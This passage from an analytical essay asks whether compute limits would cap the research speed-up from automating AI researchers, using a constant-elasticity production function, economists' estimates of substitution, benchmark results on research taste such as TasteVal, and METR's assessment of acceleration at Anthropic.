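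*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the duplication that the LessWrong commenter had predicted. In one system where agents chose their own work, two of them built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it. The researchers added an AI adviser that gave each worker a different experiment and accounted for less than 0.6% of the text the system processed. Going from one worker to 15 then cut the time needed to use up a fixed budget to about a seventh. Larger teams fell behind early on, but on a task that involved speeding up a small program they ended up almost level with the smallest. If the teams' results count as equal, λ was about 0.7 here, since 15^0.7 is about 6.7. That is well above the lowest estimates, but 15 workers is a very small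 workforce, and the best team size varied from task to task.

How a team shares its results also matters. *AIRA_2* (2026) concludes that running research agents on eight graphics chips at once helps only if the agents can build on one another's solutions. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of organising four agents, using two AI models and four tasks that involved making programs for graphics chips run faster. In the seven cases that produced a working program, agents that shared findings and had specialised roles always did best, and their programs took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working alone. In two of the seven, agents that shared findings but had no roles produced slower programs than agents working alone, with running times up to 31% longer.

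These results support Trammell's view that better organisation can raise the value of extra researchers. We cannot use them to estimate λ for AutomatedCorp, because Zhou and colleagues did not repeat their runs, vary the number of agents or match the compute that each arrangement used, and four agents are far fewer than AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers.

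## Whether limited compute for experiments caps the gain

AutomatedCorp's researchers think quickly, but they have the same supply of chips for experiments as NormalCorp's. Sceptics argue that this limits how much faster they can make progress, because researchers cannot tell which ideas work without testing them, and tests need compute. Careful planning can get more out of a fixed supply, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, progress might even slow down, because later improvements take more experiments to find.

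### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of limit, the constant-elasticity production function. Davidson applied it to AI research in his post for Forethought:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour. All three start at 1. The weight α determines how much compute matters relative to labour, and Davidson sets it to 0.5. The substitution parameter ρ describes how well labour can replace compute.

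When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). If α is 0.5 and compute is fixed, a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast, and the gain has no upper limit. When ρ is below zero, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed, Y cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). With α still at 0.5, that limit is about 6x for a ρ of −0.4 and about 30x for −0.2, however many researchers there are and however fast they think.

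Epoch AI used −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2x to 100x. He doubts they apply to AI research, because the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, while automation would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Longer-run estimates are closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast AIs might do that in days or weeks.

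Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he rejects values that imply a ceiling below 10x. He finds a ceiling that low implausible, though a sceptic could accept it. He bases his judgement on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of things abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early.

### The three companies in the formula

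Neither Greenblatt nor Davidson put the three companies through this formula, but the calculation is short. Ignore differences in talent and use the exponents behind Greenblatt's headcounts. SlowCorp then has 1/154 of NormalCorp's effective labour, and AutomatedCorp has 162 times as much. With equal compute and α at 0.5, the results are:

| ρ | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by | Ceiling |
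|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12x | 13x | None |
| −0.2 | 23x | 7x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 37x | 4x | 6x |

The symmetry premise therefore amounts to a claim that ρ is close to zero. If ρ is −0.4, SlowCorp slows down severely and AutomatedCorp gains little, so the two beliefs that Greenblatt asked people to reconcile are consistent. A reader who expects SlowCorp to fail may be assuming a low ρ, in which case its failure is weak evidence for a large speed-up at AutomatedCorp.

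Greenblatt's guess that SlowCorp would be ten times slower does not determine how much faster AutomatedCorp would be either. The guess fits a ρ near zero if compute and labour have equal weight. But it also fits a ρ of −0.4 if compute has a weight of 0.77, and in that case AutomatedCorp is less than twice as fast.

### One slow researcher and an abacus

Greenblatt objected that a ρ well below zero gives absurd answers from other starting points. He imagined a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who has the ability of a median AI company employee and thinks ten times more slowly. Using the formula, Bob could conclude that billions of superintelligences would make his field only a few times faster. The real AI industry already outpaces Bob by far more than that. Greenblatt then imagined today's researchers with only an abacus. The formula treats its two inputs alike,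 so they could conclude that modern chips would hardly help them.

Davidson replied that the calculation assumes neither researchers nor compute is a hard bottleneck at the start. Bob cannot use the chips he has, so he would pay nothing for more, and the company with the abacus would gain nothing by hiring. Real AI companies, by contrast, pay top researchers a great deal, and those researchers ask for more compute, so both inputs still seem valuable. Another commenter doubted the evidence from pay, arguing that salaries were not especially high and that famous employees help a company attract investors.

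Davidson's reply explains why Bob should not use the formula, but gives no reason to choose −0.4 over −0.1. Greenblatt's point about the growth of compute since AlexNet is more useful for choosing between them, because if ρ were low, that growth should have left the field desperately short of labour by now. Davidson found this compelling against the simple version of the formula and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

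Greenblatt thought a cap of around 10x might hold in a model where a shortage of compute can hold back progress but a shortage of labour cannot. More compute would always help, and labour would multiply the result up to some maximum. He found this somewhat plausible, although it implies that extra labour eventually adds nothing, even if compute grows too.

### Near-frontier experiments

Davidson then offered a stronger version of the bottleneck view, in which the scarce input is near-frontier experiments rather than compute. Suppose that each experiment must use at least 1% as much compute as the largest current training run. The maximum number of experiments a company can run is then 100 times its total compute divided by the compute used for that training run. Both quantities have grown enormously, but Davidson guessed that the number of possible experiments had fallen slightly over the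 past decade, while effective labour had grown about tenfold. These trends are compatible with a ρ of −0.4.

This version also explains why AI companies keep spending heavily on compute as chips get cheaper, since they need more of it just to keep up with their own training runs. Davidson had argued against it in his Forethought post, writing that the world's supply of near-frontier experiments had shrunk over ten years but algorithmic progress had not slowed. A commenter answered that individual companies might have kept their own number of experiments steady. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size.

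Greenblatt's figures show how scarce these experiments could be at AutomatedCorp, though he does not make the calculation. He supposes that training its AIs took about 10^28 operations and that an H100 does 10^15 operations a second. If the company used its chips for nothing else, 10 million H100-years would be enough for about 3,000 experiments at 1% of the scale of that training run. That is nearly one for each researcher at NormalCorp, but only one for every 60 or so at AutomatedCorp, where they would have to last fifty subjective years.

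Whether that matters depends on how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. Greenblatt found it implausible that they would learn little from experiments well below the frontier but still large in absolute terms. Davidson asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models, tool use or training from human feedback by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Such models may be too weak for any of these to work, in which case the experiments would have shown nothing.

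Another commenter pointed out that many published ideas help small models but fail or do harm at larger scales. The commenter guessed that companies usually test a new method with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute, but had no inside knowledge. To support this, the commenter quoted an interview in which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that researchers never know whether a trend will hold and must keep doing big runs to find out.

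Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could get around the problem by aiming for a smaller training run. With a target of 10^25 operations, it would use about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss he equated to slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress. The same chips could then run about 3 million experiments, each using 1% of the target compute. Davidson agreed that this strategy was plausible.

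At a speed-up of 10x, AutomatedCorp would make up those four years in about five months. The comparison with GPT-2 is also much weaker, because a run of 10^25 operations is thousands of times larger than GPT-2's. The plan could still fail if important methods work only on the largest models, but having a fixed number of near-frontier experiments limits the company much less when it can choose where the frontier is.

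Greenblatt also argued that a strong version of the view would make all past algorithmic progress irrelevant to a future AI trained with ten or a hundred times more compute. That cannot be entirely right, because companies still use old inventions such as the transformer, the model design behind today's language models. The commenter who had quoted Douglas did not accept the implication, and held that old gains accumulate but each new one takes more resources to find. That would make progress harder over time, but it sets no particular limit on the first speed-up from automation.

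### Estimates from company records

As one commenter told Greenblatt, we can't infer ρ from the growth of compute relative to labour alone, because chips also became much cheaper relative to researchers. The useful evidence is how strongly companies respond to that change in price. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets relatively cheaper, compute must be a good substitute for labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this response at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024.

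They report the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Their model with ordinary compute gives a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling. Their model with near-frontier experiments gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

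The second estimate deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate avoids that problem by leaving out the size of frontier models, but that is the factor that matters in Davidson's stronger version. Both estimates also rely on rough wage data and on headcounts that include staff who do no research.

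Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed in a post that compute budgets be randomised, to separate the effect of compute from that of the people and projects that receive it. They also want to test how well methods from small training runs work in large ones, but concede that few organisations could afford the largest tests.

They also estimate from AI companies' spending that compute should have a weight of about two-thirds. With that weight, AutomatedCorp's speed-up falls from 13x to about 5x even when ρ is 0. SlowCorp's slowdown also falls to about 5x, so the symmetry premise can hold without supporting Greenblatt's numbers.

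Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, forecasts an initial speed-up between 2x and 32x, with a median of 8x. They assume a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times faster. They list Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment as one way to estimate the gain, but record its result only as a "big multiplier". Their numerical estimates come from other methods, including surveys of researchers and a simple economic model that gives 15x. They chose a lower median to be conservative, noting that weaker AIs may already have found the easier improvements.

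The economic model sets ρ to 0, so it cannot test whether limited compute caps the gain. In one of the surveys, researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of their usual compute would slow them by 40%, from which the interviewers derived a speed-up of 21x. AutomatedCorp's researchers would each have far less than a tenth, so applying this estimate to them requires extrapolating well beyond what the interviewees considered.

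### What longer thinking between experiments is worth

A company with plenty of chips still has to wait for one experiment to finish before it can use the result to design the next. Davidson considered a model in which the number of experiments per day limits progress. He did not believe it, because in other sciences it would imply that more research effort becomes useless beyond some point, and no field has reached that point. But he expected some limit of this kind to apply.

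One LessWrong commenter thought the real question was how much better the next experiments get from thinking about earlier results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some of the first direct evidence. It uses eight AI research tasks to test one part of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting their results. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate AI programmer carries it out on one H100, and the model reads the report and designs the next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

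The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same budgets and programmer, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less chip time to match the experts' results, with an average advantage of 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15x to 4.37x). In the formula, better taste acts like extra compute, so it raises the ceiling. If a 2.3x advantage over a company's present researchers held throughout frontier research, a ceiling of 6x would become about 13x.

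Jaffe and Sherburn tested what extra thinking adds by running an older model, Opus 5.0, at three levels of reasoning effort. They then added a version that had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) or the current experiment had finished. This version often predicted an experiment's result and decided what would make it stop the experiment early. Chip efficiency rose with the amount of thinking. The last version was 1.38 times as efficient as the same model at its ordinary maximum effort, for 53% more total cost, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86x to 2.18x, so the final increase in thinking may have gained nothing.

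Having a larger token budget is different from thinking faster. The chip budget in these tests doesn't count time when the chip is idle, so a model can think for a long time without using it up. The tests therefore measure the value of more thought per experiment, not the value of getting that thought sooner. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster could fit more thought into the same wait and also leave the chips idle for less time. The extra thinking in the tests was also much less than AutomatedCorp's fifty years, and the gains might run out long before that.

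Researchers can save compute by predicting the results of some experiments instead of running them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the maximum that random variation allows.

These results came from tasks with a quick, reliable score and a single chip. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and none of the human ones did either. The experiments also ran one at a time, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that finishing in half the time on the same hardware is different from needing half the hardware.

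METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that models had larger weaknesses on tasks where success is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AutomatedCorp's researchers would have to be far better at such work, because choosing the right question saves more compute than tuning an experiment that was badly chosen.

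### Acceleration in 2026

In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering by around 1.4x at the start of 2026. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a later Greenblatt model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the constant-elasticity formula with ρ = 0. If all research labour had become 1.4 times as productive, progress under this model would have been about 1.2 times as fast. For AutomatedCorp, the model gives about 16x before any allowance for talent, which is within Greenblatt's original range.

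By autumn, research at Anthropic seemed to have sped up more than that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

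Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as evidence against strong bottleneck views, since extra labour had roughly doubled the pace without running into a compute limit. He still thought it plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later. The formula supports his caution. With equal weights and a ρ of −1, extra labour can never raise the pace beyond 2x, so a true doubling from labour alone would rule out a ρ of −1 or lower. But doubling the pace would take 4 times the labour if ρ is 0 and about 5 times if ρ is −0.4, and nobody has measured Anthropic's effective labour well enough to distinguish between those values.

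The doubling may not have come from labour alone, either. Tadepalli argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for the growth in compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. AutomatedCorp would have to speed up without extra compute.
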